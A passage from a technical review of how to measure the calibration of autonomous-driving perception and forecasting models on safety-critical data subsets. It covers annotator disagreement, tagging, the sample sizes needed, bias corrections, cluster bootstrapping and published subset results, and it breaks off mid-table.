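For *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, four students each labelled a quarter of the images for properties such as hazard severity, and two reviewers checked everything. No image had several independent labels, so nobody could calculate how far the students would have agreed. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023) has a better design for subjective labels. At least five licensed drivers watched each video and marked the road users they would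 watch out for if they took over at the moment it ended. Because the video stopped there, what happened next could not influence their answers. An evaluator could build one subset from objects that every driver marked and another from objects that at least one marked, then compare the results.

### When the correct answer is ambiguous

Annotators also disagree about what an image shows, and most datasets keep only the majority vote. Suppose that for each of many blurred shapes, 70% of annotators choose "pedestrian" and the detector gives that label a confidence of 0.95. The majority label is always "pedestrian", so the detector looks underconfident by 0.05, but compared with the share of annotators who chose "pedestrian", it is overconfident by 0.25.

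Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They computed the ECE both against the majority label and against labels drawn at random in proportion to the votes. In an artificial example with one ambiguous group of inputs, a standard correction of the confidences lowered the ECE against the majority label from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against the randomly drawn labels from 0.063 to 0.096.

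The same problem appeared with real annotators on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. Fitting the correction to majority labels left one network with an ECE of 0.043 against the randomly drawn labels. Fitting it to all the votes reduced this to 0.015, and using a single randomly chosen vote per image worked about as well. The error left by the majority-label correction grew steadily with the annotators' disagreement. Dark, foggy or half-hidden cases probably cause more disagreement, so majority labels could hide more overconfidence in a safety-critical subset than in the rest of the data.

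Tao and colleagues treat the spread of annotators' votes as the right target. This makes sense when no further fact could settle the question, but there is a correct answer to whether a shape on the road is a pedestrian, and the votes may not reflect it. If 70% of annotators see a pedestrian in each of 1,000 blurred shapes, the actual number of pedestrians could be 500 or 900. Later video frames or another sensor can often show whether a shape is a pedestrian, so evaluators should use them where possible and treat votes as a substitute when such evidence is unavailable.

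### Computed scores and simulation

Computing criticality from positions and speeds avoids much of the disagreement between annotators, and anyone can repeat the calculation, but errors in the boxes still affect the result. If box positions are typically off by 0.2 metres, independently in each frame, a speed calculated from two nuScenes frames half a second apart is typically off by 0.57 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle approaching a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at 30 km/h has to brake at 2.0 m/s² to stop in time, and that speed error can raise the calculated figure to 2.3 m/s². Using more frames reduces the error, and repeating the calculation with slightly altered boxes shows how many cases enter or leave the subset.

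A simulator removes these errors because it stores the exact state of everything in the scene, including hidden pedestrians and the vehicle's planned path. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses a rule to mark each state of an image-controlled robot as safe or unsafe, while the models that predict safety receive only images. An evaluator selecting a calibration subset should apply such a rule to the current state, because choosing runs that later crashed would select by outcome.

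A simulated subset can have perfect membership labels and still give the wrong calibration figure for a real camera, because simulated images can differ from real ones. Hoss and colleagues point out that real sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce, so real-world tests remain essential.

### Tagging by vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can tag large datasets cheaply. Yoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on 800 images from northern Europe with known weather, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day. The table gives the share of images it tagged correctly:

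| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model only had to answer "fog", not judge its density, so the 9% means that it rarely recognised light fog at night as fog. Two other models scored 4% and 5%. Qwen3-VL-8B would put 74 of the 200 foggy night images into a fog subset, and 65 of those 74 would show dense fog. A calibration figure for "fog at night" would therefore mostly measure calibration in dense fog and provide very little evidence about light fog. All three models were small, with 2 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

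Some errors came from ambiguity in what a tag means. The model answered "snow" for 53 of the 200 images in clear weather, and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. The answer "snow" is a mistake if the subset is about visibility, but it may be more useful than the official label if the subset is about braking distance.

Overall accuracy can hide such failures. In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025), the best model for weather had an accuracy of 76.7% but an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 37.5%. For time of day, the figures were 90.7% and 54.1%. Differences this large usually mean that a model does well on common tags and poorly on rare ones, which are often needed for a safety evaluation. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model recognised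 every snowy scene and over 90% of clear ones but mistook some rainy scenes for clear.

Training a tagger on the tags it will assign can make its labels more reliable. Elhenawy, Ashqar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on labelled driving videos and reached an F1 score of 91.1%. But an evaluator still needs the tagger's error rate for the particular condition and dataset being evaluated.

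Tags for interactions are harder to obtain than tags for weather. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to propose safety-critical subsets. The researchers dropped one proposed subset, interactions at pedestrian crossings, because they could not identify it reliably from image statistics and detector outputs. They also caution that their detector-based subsets are only rough substitutes for complete labels.

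### Automatic search for subsets

An evaluator can use software to search for groups of cases in which a model performs badly, instead of tagging cases for a known danger. *Domino* (2022), an early example, searches for such groups among the numerical representations that a neural network computes from images. Each group should match a concept an expert would recognise, but *GH-ESD* (2025) observes that groups found this way often have no clear meaning. *HiBug2* (2025) starts with understandable tags, such as whether an object is partly hidden, and looks for combinations of tags for which the model makes many errors. Its results are easier to interpret, but they depend on the accuracy of the tags.

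Decision trees can search directly for groups where a model's confidence is wrong, including groups that nobody thought to define. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) tested language models on factual questions, using both predefined groups and a decision-tree method for estimating grouping loss. One model's confidence in people's birth dates seemed well calibrated overall, but when the researchers grouped people by nationality, they found that it was far off for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the test.

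A discovered group may not be representative of the concept it seems to capture. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of cyclists at dusk, and the detector is wrong on 100 of them. A search might return a group of 60 such images containing 30 errors, which would suggest an error rate of 50% for cyclists at dusk when the actual rate is 10%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes this as a known problem, in which models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on the complete concept. The evaluator therefore has to collect all the cyclists at dusk, including those the detector handled well, before measuring calibration. Trying many groups also raises the risk of a chance finding.

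These searches look for errors regardless of their consequences, so the groups they find aren't necessarily dangerous. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used a search tool to examine a car detector, and the tool returned 13 groups. The errors in one group occurred mainly at an airport, and the group with the most missed cars consisted largely of streets with overlapping cars. Missing a car in a parked row may not matter, but missing one that is pulling out from behind another could cause a crash. An evaluator can separate these cases by computing the required deceleration for each member of the group. These searches also can't find pedestrians who are missing from both the detections and the labels, because comparing the two shows no error.

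## How many examples does a subset need?

Even a perfectly calibrated detector has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the share of correct detections in each bin differs from the confidence by chance. The ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so they add up instead of cancelling. The differences are larger when there are fewer cases, which makes small subsets look worse calibrated than large ones.

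### The expected gap of a calibrated bin

Suppose a bin holds $n$ detections, each with confidence $p$, and the detector is calibrated. If each detection is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the accuracy in the bin varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Unless the bin is very small, the gap roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The average absolute value of such a quantity is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected gap is

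$$\mathbb{E}\,|d| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

where $\pi$ is the mathematical constant. At a confidence of 0.9, this is 0.054 for 20 detections and 0.005 for 2,000. The exact value for 20 detections is 0.051, so the approximation works well even there.

The earlier subset of 200 critical detections had 40 at a confidence of 0.5, 60 at 0.7 and 100 at 0.9. With these counts, a perfectly calibrated detector would by chance have an average ECE of 0.039 on the subset and 0.0045 on the other 9,800 detections, so its calibration would look more than eight times worse on the critical ones. The ECE measured on the subset was 0.135, too far above 0.039 for chance to be a likely explanation.

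More bins make the problem worse. If the bins are equally full and have similar confidences, the expected ECE of a calibrated detector grows with the square root of the number of bins, so going from 3 bins to 15 more than doubles it.

The same effect occurs in medicine. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, tested a model that predicts deaths after a heart attack, using a version of the ECE with a smooth curve instead of bins. This ECE averaged 0.0130 on samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 on samples of 32,000, for the same models and the same pool of patients. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 0.0120 on 500 patients, so samples of that size were almost useless for measuring calibration.

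The bias shrinks when the true gap is large. If a bin's true gap is more than about two standard deviations from zero, the measured gap rarely has the wrong sign, so taking the absolute value adds little bias.

The signed gap doesn't have this bias because it involves no absolute value. For a calibrated detector with the confidences above, the signed gap has a standard error of 0.028 on 200 detections, so the measured gap of +0.135 is 4.8 standard errors from zero. It therefore seems best to report the signed gap first for a small subset.

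### Corrected estimates

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, studied a correction from weather forecasting. It applies to the squared calibration error, which averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\,d_b^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_b\,(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates the amount that sampling noise adds to each squared gap. For a calibrated detector, the corrected squared error averages zero and is sometimes negative. On the 200 detections, the correction lowers the square root of the squared error only from 0.142 to 0.129, because most of the error comes from miscalibration.

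Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a model with $B$ possible output values, the number of examples needed for a rough estimate of calibration error grows with $\sqrt{B}$ instead of $B$, provided none of the values is too rare. If the evaluator creates the values by binning continuous confidences, the estimate misses errors that cancel within a bin.

Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic correction for the ordinary ECE. They simulate new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the measured accuracy, see how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster integral. Both versions need reasonably full bins. If all 20 detections in a bin with confidence 0.9 are correct, which happens 12% of the time with a calibrated detector, the simulated accuracies don't vary.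 The bin gets no correction, and its whole gap of 0.10 stays in the ECE.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) used simulated outputs resembling those of ten image classifiers, so the true error was known. Bins with equal numbers of outputs gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The paper also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding more for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This "sweep" had the least bias on realistic, miscalibrated models, especially in small samples, while the older correction did better on perfectly calibrated ones.

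The sweep assumes that more confident outputs are more accurate. This assumption is reasonable for a whole test set but could fail on a critical subset, for example if a detector is most confident about people on roadside advertising posters. With a few hundred cases, a chance dip in accuracy can also stop the sweep after a few bins, leaving bins so wide that errors cancel within them.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues proposed a newer correction, called global inversion, in 2026. It shrinks every gap on the measured curve by the same factor, chosen so that the smaller gaps plus chance would produce the measured average. For the three bins of the 200 detections, it lowers the ECE from 0.135 to 0.130.

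In simulations with 250 to 4,000 cases, global inversion reduced the average estimate for perfectly calibrated models from 0.0245 to 0.0083. For miscalibrated models, it removed most of the bias, but the typical error of a single estimate fell only from 0.0127 to 0.0124 because individual estimates still vary by chance. The method also overcorrected somewhat when the true error was moderate or large. In a safety evaluation, that would make an overconfident detector look better than it is, so the report should include both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

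Berta and colleagues' method, which tends to understate miscalibration, recovered a median of 84% of the true error on yes-or-no tasks. They also proved that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

### Testing for miscalibration

An evaluator can also use consistency resampling to test whether a calibrated model would plausibly produce the measured ECE. The evaluator keeps the subset's confidences, marks each detection as correct at random with a probability equal to its confidence, computes the ECE, and repeats this thousands of times. For the 200 detections, about 5% of the simulated ECEs would exceed 0.07, and the measured ECE of 0.135 is well above that.

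*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for miscalibration based on a corrected squared error. The test computes this error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and reports miscalibration if any result is too large. A small number of bins is good for detecting a broad shift, while a large number can detect overconfidence and underconfidence that alternate over short ranges.

The test limits false alarms for any calibrated model, but its guarantee of detecting miscalibration holds only if the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Lee and colleagues proved that no test can reliably detect miscalibration without some smoothness.

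Lee and colleagues provide explicit thresholds for their test but call them conservative. On 200 cases, the version of the test that tries many bin numbers would report miscalibration only if the typical gap reached about 0.40, so these thresholds are useless for most subsets. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by consistency resampling instead. Their simulations of the test's sensitivity used 2,000 to 10,000 cases, so they don't show how well the test works on a few hundred.

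A network can also fail a calibration test that another network with a higher ECE passes. On a collection of small photographs, a network with an ECE of 0.62% after correction failed the test, while another with 1.13% after the same kind of correction passed.

### Frames from the same encounter

The methods above assume independent cases, but video frames are not independent. A camera recording ten frames per second captures a 20-second encounter in 200 frames, with the same person, light and parked cars in nearly all of them. If the detector makes a mistake in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

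Suppose a subset contains 4,000 "pedestrian" detections, 200 from each of 20 encounters, all with a confidence of 0.90. In 16 encounters, 195 of the 200 detections are correct. In the other four, only 60 are correct, perhaps because the detector keeps reporting reflections in a shop window. Overall accuracy is 0.84, so the signed gap is +0.06.

If the frames were independent, the standard error would be 0.006 and the 95% interval would run from +0.05 to +0.07, which looks like clear evidence of overconfidence. To get an interval that allows for the dependence, the evaluator resamples whole encounters, a procedure called a cluster bootstrap:

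1. Draw 20 encounters at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Pool all the detections from the drawn encounters and compute the signed gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval now runs from −0.04 to +0.20, so 4,000 frames are not enough to tell whether the detector is badly overconfident or slightly underconfident.

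A standard formula shows how little the extra frames contribute. If each encounter has $m$ frames, and the errors of two frames from the same encounter have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ frames are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. In this example $\rho$ is about 0.57, so the 4,000 frames are worth about 35. Recording ten times as many frames of the same encounters would still give about 35. Two hundred new encounters would help much more.

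Encounters can also depend on one another, as when several come from one drive with a dirty lens or in heavy rain. The evaluator should then resample whole drives. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) used a two-stage bootstrap for image classifiers, drawing training runs first and then data splits within each run. An evaluator could likewise draw drives first and then encounters within each drive.

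When there are few encounters, the cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow, and its resamples cannot include a kind of failure that is absent from the data. If the detector fails in one encounter in 20, a sample of 20 encounters has a 36% chance of containing no failures.

Bootstrapping the ECE instead of the signed gap causes further problems. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that each resampled ECE is also biased upwards, which shifts the interval upwards, and that the interval never includes zero. In *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024), bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error was small. The paper derives an interval for the squared error that can include zero, and *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals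 via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) derives one for the absolute error. The coverage of both intervals is guaranteed only as the number of cases grows without limit, and Sun and colleagues' interval also requires independent cases. For video, a cluster bootstrap of the signed gap therefore seems the better choice.

### Examining many subsets

Suppose a detector is calibrated on 20 separate subsets, and an evaluator measures the calibration gap on each from 200 independent detections, with a standard error of 0.028. The largest of the 20 signed gaps will average +0.052 by chance. If the evaluator tests each subset at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

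The worst group's result is biased even when there are only a few groups. Octadion and colleagues found that the lowest coverage among four groups was 0.018 to 0.045 below the average of the four, which is about the gap chance would produce if every group's true coverage were as intended.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 subsets, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and the gap needed for a finding rises from 0.055 to 0.085. Lee and colleagues use the same correction for the different numbers of bins in their test. Holm's method gives the same protection and is at least as sensitive. It sorts the subsets by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the detector is calibrated) and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For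 a long list of subsets from an automated search, the Benjamini–Hochberg method may be more useful, because it limits the expected share of findings that are false instead of the chance of any false finding.

The number of tests has to include everything the evaluator tried. If someone tries five thresholds for required deceleration and reports the one with the largest gap, that counts as five tests.

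All of these corrections make real miscalibration harder to detect, and missing it can be worse than a false alarm in a safety evaluation. So it is better to choose a few subsets in advance, based on what could injure someone, and test only those.

A second held-out set allows a wider search. The evaluator divides the recordings in two, searches the first part for the worst subset, records its membership rule and measures calibration on the second part. If only one subset is tested on the second part, the result needs no correction for the search. A gap of +0.052 that arose by chance in the first part will average zero in the second. Each drive has to stay in one part, or frames of the same encounter would appear in both. Using half the data for the final measurement makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide.

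### How much driving data a given gap requires

The number of cases needed depends on the confidence $c$, the true accuracy $a$ and the error rates the evaluator accepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 0.842\sqrt{a(1-a)}\bigr)^2}{(c-a)^2}$$

independent cases:

| Situation | Signed gap of 0.05 | Signed gap of 0.10 |
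|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9, one subset | 316 | 86 |
| Confidence 0.7, one subset | 676 | 172 |
| Confidence 0.9, one of 20 subsets, Bonferroni correction | 584 | 155 |

Halving the gap requires roughly four times as many cases. Feifel and colleagues counted 348 foreground pedestrians in the Cityscapes validation images. That would be just enough for a gap of 0.05 in the first row, if the detector found nearly all of them and their errors were independent.

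If one scene in 1,000 qualifies and provides one case, 316 cases require 316,000 scenes, or about 1,760 hours of driving at 20 seconds per scene. Detecting a gap of 0.10 requires 86,000 scenes, or about 480 hours. At this rate, nuScenes, which has 1,000 scenes, would contain one qualifying scene. The roughly 170,000 Waymo scenes that Stoler and colleagues scored would contain about 170, enough to detect a gap of 0.10 but not 0.05.

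Using many frames from each encounter reduces these numbers only moderately. If the gap varies between encounters as much as in the example of 20 encounters, detecting an average gap of 0.05 takes about 240 encounters, and detecting one of 0.10 takes about 60.

The recordings have to be this long, but annotators may not have to label all of them. If software can apply the membership rule without labels, for example by selecting dark frames where the map shows a crossing, annotators only need to label the scenes it selects.

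For predicted distances and sizes, the first row also applies to the coverage of 90% intervals, because each interval either contains the true value or doesn't. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean squared normalised residual has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.10 for 200 cases. About 100 cases are then enough to detect errors 20% larger than predicted. The evaluator needs more cases if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

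### What 50, 500 and 5,000 cases can show

The following figures assume independent cases with the same mix of confidences as the 200 detections:

| Independent cases | Average ECE of a calibrated detector | 95% margin on the signed gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.077 | ±0.11 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.025 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | ±0.011 | 0.016 |

A sample of 50 cases can reveal severe overconfidence, such as the gap of +0.30 in the earlier example of 10,000 detections, but an ECE computed from it is hardly worth reporting. Fifty cases are also too few to show that a detector is calibrated, because a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of +0.11.

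With 500 cases, an evaluator can usually detect a signed gap of 0.05 in one subset, but not in smaller groups within it, such as children at night. Tests based on binned errors were less sensitive in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. They reliably detected only calibration errors above 10% with fewer than 500 examples, and needed more than 10,000 to detect an error of 2%. A single signed gap needs fewer cases because it pools all of them, but it can miss errors of opposite sign because they cancel out.

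With 5,000 cases, the evaluator can divide the subset into ten groups of 500 or examine each confidence bin separately. Statistical significance becomes less informative at this size. Lane notes that with a large enough sample, a test will reject any real model, since none is perfectly calibrated. The evaluator then has to judge whether a calibration gap of, say, 0.02 would change what the vehicle does.

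Checking very high confidences takes more data than the table suggests. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.999 to the road being clear. If it is well calibrated, about one such output in 1,000 should be wrong. If the evaluator finds no errors in 50 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With no errors in 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%, six times the rate implied by the model's confidence. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

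## What have subset measurements found?

Researchers have measured calibration in bad weather, at long range, near the edges of images and during particular driving manoeuvres. It is often worse in these conditions than on ordinary data, but sometimes no worse, and the error is not always in the dangerous direction. None of these conditions is the same as danger. No published study seems to have ranked scenes or objects by criticality and measured calibration on the highest-ranked ones, although one may exist. The closest is a 2022 measurement of calibration in the area directly in front of a vehicle.

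### Bad weather and disturbed sensors

In 2026, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two detectors on nuScenes, one using six cameras and one using lidar. They then repeated the test on MultiCorrupt, a version of the same recordings with artificial snow, fog, darkness and other disturbances, each at three strengths. The traffic is identical, so any change comes from the disturbance. A detection counted as correct if its centre was within 2 metres of the object's, and all ten classes had equal weight. The figures below are averages over twelve confidence cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60 and, for the disturbed data, over all disturbances. "Coverage error" is the area between the curves of intended and observed coverage, which can be at most 50%:

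| Measure | Cameras, ordinary | Cameras, disturbed | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection ECE | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Coverage error, position | 4.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Coverage error, size | 4.6% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Coverage error, orientation | 11.4% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 16.3% |

The detection ECE rose by about half for both detectors, while the coverage errors rose by only 10 to 37%. Part of the difference may come from the matching rule, because coverage includes only detections that match an object. If snow shifts a box by 3 metres, the box becomes a false alarm and no longer affects coverage.

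Neither measure shows whether an estimate is too high or too low. In the examples Beemelmanns and colleagues plot for ordinary data, confidences were too high, and box uncertainties were too small in some cases and too large in others.

In darkness, the camera detector's coverage error for position was 4.2%, slightly lower than on ordinary images, but its errors for size and orientation rose. After a standard correction fitted to ordinary images, the detector's ECE was 3.0% on ordinary images, 5.9% in fog, 8.4% in darkness and 9.1% in excessive brightness. Testing only in darkness and fog would have missed excessive brightness, the condition with the highest ECE.

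Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained the camera detector on the Boston scenes and tested it on the Singapore scenes. They describe box geometry as relatively unaffected by the change of city, but the coverage error for position was 10.1%, more than twice the figure in the ordinary test. The smaller amount of training data may explain some of the increase.

Artificial fog may not look like real fog. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used DAWN, a collection of about a thousand real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. They trained a second model on 21,831 BDD100K frames to estimate the probability that each box from an unchanged YOLOv8x detector contains a real object. On other BDD100K frames, the second model's ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog images, however, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about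 9.1% contained real objects.

The model was therefore underconfident in fog, and this was the dangerous direction. Taylor and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system keeps a box if its probability $p$ of being real satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the limit is 9.1%. If boxes at that limit are really objects 17% of the time, the system discards boxes that it should keep, as if a missed object were only about five times as bad as a false alarm, half the ratio the user chose.

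The contrast between 0.11 points and 8 points exaggerates the effect of fog. The BDD100K training frames had about 150 candidate boxes each, far more than there were objects. If the test frames were similar, the many easy boxes with probabilities near zero lowered the ECE. DAWN also differs from BDD100K in its cameras and locations, so fog is not the only possible cause.

Taylor and colleagues also tested how well confidence cut-offs carry over between conditions. They chose each cut-off so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a single cut-off for all of DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% in fog. On BDD100K, with a cut-off fitted to clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night. Separate cut-offs for each night condition brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

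These miss rates are not evidence of miscalibration. Objects are harder to see at night, so a perfectly calibrated detector would give many of them lower confidences, and a fixed cut-off would then discard more of them. Developers who use a cut-off therefore have to check the miss rate in each condition, even if the confidences are calibrated there. Lowering the cut-off could not recover every missed object, since 11 to 18% of the objects had no matching box at any confidence.

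For models that label laser points, the effect of a disturbance depends heavily on the model and the dataset. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, measured the ECE of several such models on artificially disturbed versions of nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, a set of laser scans from German streets. Two of the models, MinkUNet and FRNet, had these results:

| Disturbance | MinkUNet, nuScenes | FRNet, nuScenes | MinkUNet, SemanticKITTI | FRNet, SemanticKITTI |
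|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Fog | 5.5% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Snow | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 33.7% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| Interference between lidars | 13.6% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 20.9% |
| Missing laser beams | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

Snow increased MinkUNet's ECE on nuScenes more than fivefold but had little effect on FRNet's. Motion blur affected FRNet much more than MinkUNet. Missing laser beams hardly changed ECE on nuScenes and slightly reduced it on SemanticKITTI. One model's ECE in snow is therefore a poor guide to another's, and "bad weather" is too broad a category for a single calibration figure.

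Training on bad weather does not necessarily remove the problem. Kong and colleagues also trained and tested three models on SemanticSTF, which contains real laser scans from snow, fog and rain. The models' ECEs were between 5.3% and 5.9%, compared with 2.8% to 3.5% for the same designs on SemanticKITTI. SemanticSTF is much smaller, with 2,076 scans, so a lack of training data may explain part of the gap.

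### Driving manoeuvres

*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divided recordings by what the vehicle was doing. Its model, GameFormer, forecasts where road users will be over the next eight seconds, so the study tests forecasting rather than object detection. The data came from nuPlan, a collection of over 1,300 hours of real driving.

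They built the intervals by conformal prediction, which sets the width from past errors. For each type of scenario, they measured the forecast errors on separate calibration data, found the size that the desired share of errors did not exceed, and added that margin to new forecasts. GameFormer proposes several possible paths. A forecast counted as covering the truth if the road user stayed inside the intervals around at least one proposed path at every moment:

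| Scenario | Coverage, target 80% | Coverage, target 90% | Coverage, target 95% | Average area at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 82.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 233 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 691 m² |
| "Roundabout" | 84.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 118 m² |
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96 m² |

Coverage fell below the target only for lane changes, by 1.7 percentage points at 90% and 1.3 at 95%. Chance could explain a shortfall of 1.7 points if there were fewer than about 1,200 independent test cases. In normal driving, the intervals were wider than necessary, so they overestimated the uncertainty. Coverage at intersections was close to the target, although they might be expected to be the hardest case.

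These good results are expected, because Shu and colleagues fitted the intervals to each scenario separately. They give no coverage figures for a single set of intervals fitted to all the data. Intersections needed about seven times the area of normal driving, so a common width would probably be too small at intersections and too large on ordinary roads, but still correct on average.

The coverage figures use the best of several proposed paths, which is a generous standard because a vehicle's planner has to act before it is clear which path is right. The figures for the "roundabout" category may also have little to do with roundabouts, since the category consists of scenes that nuPlan tags as pick-up and drop-off areas.

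### Distance and position in the image

Kong and colleagues also grouped laser points by distance in 5-metre steps. The model labelled points farther from the vehicle less accurately, but its confidence did not fall to match, so it was overconfident at medium and long range.

Whether this overconfidence is a safety problem depends on the vehicle's speed. Feifel and colleagues' stopping distances for a slippery road imply that overconfidence at 40 metres matters little for emergency braking at 30 km/h but could lead to a collision at 50 km/h. A result for "distant points" combines both situations and also includes buildings and trees that the vehicle will never approach.

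Work on subsets of camera images began with position in the image. In 2020, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* mapped the calibration error of R-FCN, an object detector, across the images of COCO. The error grew towards the edges and also varied with box width and height. The paper says this matters for safety because a pedestrian who steps into the road from the side first appears at the edge of the image. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues, 2021) also found that detections near the border of COCO images tend to be worse calibrated than those near the centre.

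Results on COCO's everyday photographs are only indirect evidence about traffic. An object at the edge of a photograph is often partly cut off, which makes it harder to recognise and to box accurately. On a vehicle with several cameras with overlapping views, another image may show the whole object.

Sample size could also produce part of the pattern. A box has its centre close to the edge only if it is narrow or short, so bins at the edge probably contain fewer detections, and chance alone then makes their gaps larger. Dividing detections by several quantities at once also makes bins small. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) measured calibration by confidence, position and size together, using five bins for each of five quantities, or 3,125 bins in total, and left out those with fewer than eight detections. In a bin with exactly eight detections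 at a confidence of 0.9, a perfectly calibrated detector has an average gap of 0.086. Leaving out bins with fewer detections limits this effect but also removes the rarest combinations of position and size, which may include critical ones.

For the ordinary detection ECE, which uses only confidence, Küppers reports the following results for eight classes of people and vehicles. He counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3:

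| Detector and dataset | Detection ECE, IoU of at least 0.50 | Detection ECE, IoU of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.153 | 0.294 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 0.083 | 0.151 |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 0.108 | 0.296 |

Subtracting these figures from an ECE that also uses position and size does not show whether calibration is worse at the edges of the image. Küppers warns that ECEs computed with different sets of quantities are not comparable, because the bins differ. To compare the edges with the centre, an evaluator has to use the same confidence bins for both and report both results.

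### The area in front of the vehicle

Dreissig and colleagues grouped laser points by class, and Sicking and colleagues tested on night images. Like the studies above, they did not choose their subsets by danger. Feifel and colleagues, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi, selected or weighted objects by danger, but they measured detection, not calibration.

Researchers could measure calibration on these objects with public data such as nuScenes. Having too few cases would probably be a problem, as it was in the most similar study.

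In *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, Kängsepp and Kull (2022) argue that a planner needs the probability that the detector has missed someone on the road ahead. They trained the FIERY model on nuScenes to mark pedestrians on a bird's-eye map of the vehicle's surroundings. The map covers 100 by 100 metres in half-metre cells, and the model gives each cell a probability of containing part of a pedestrian.

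To get a probability for an area 10 by 20 metres in front of the vehicle, they removed the places where the model had detected a pedestrian and added up the probabilities of the remaining cells. They divided the sum by five because a pedestrian typically covers five cells. The area is defined only by position, which avoids selection by outcome.

Kängsepp and Kull then computed the ECE for single cells, for detected pedestrians and for the area ahead. They did this with the original probabilities and again after a correction fitted to the cells:

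| Output | Original ECE | Original error | ECE after correcting cells |
|---|---|---|---|
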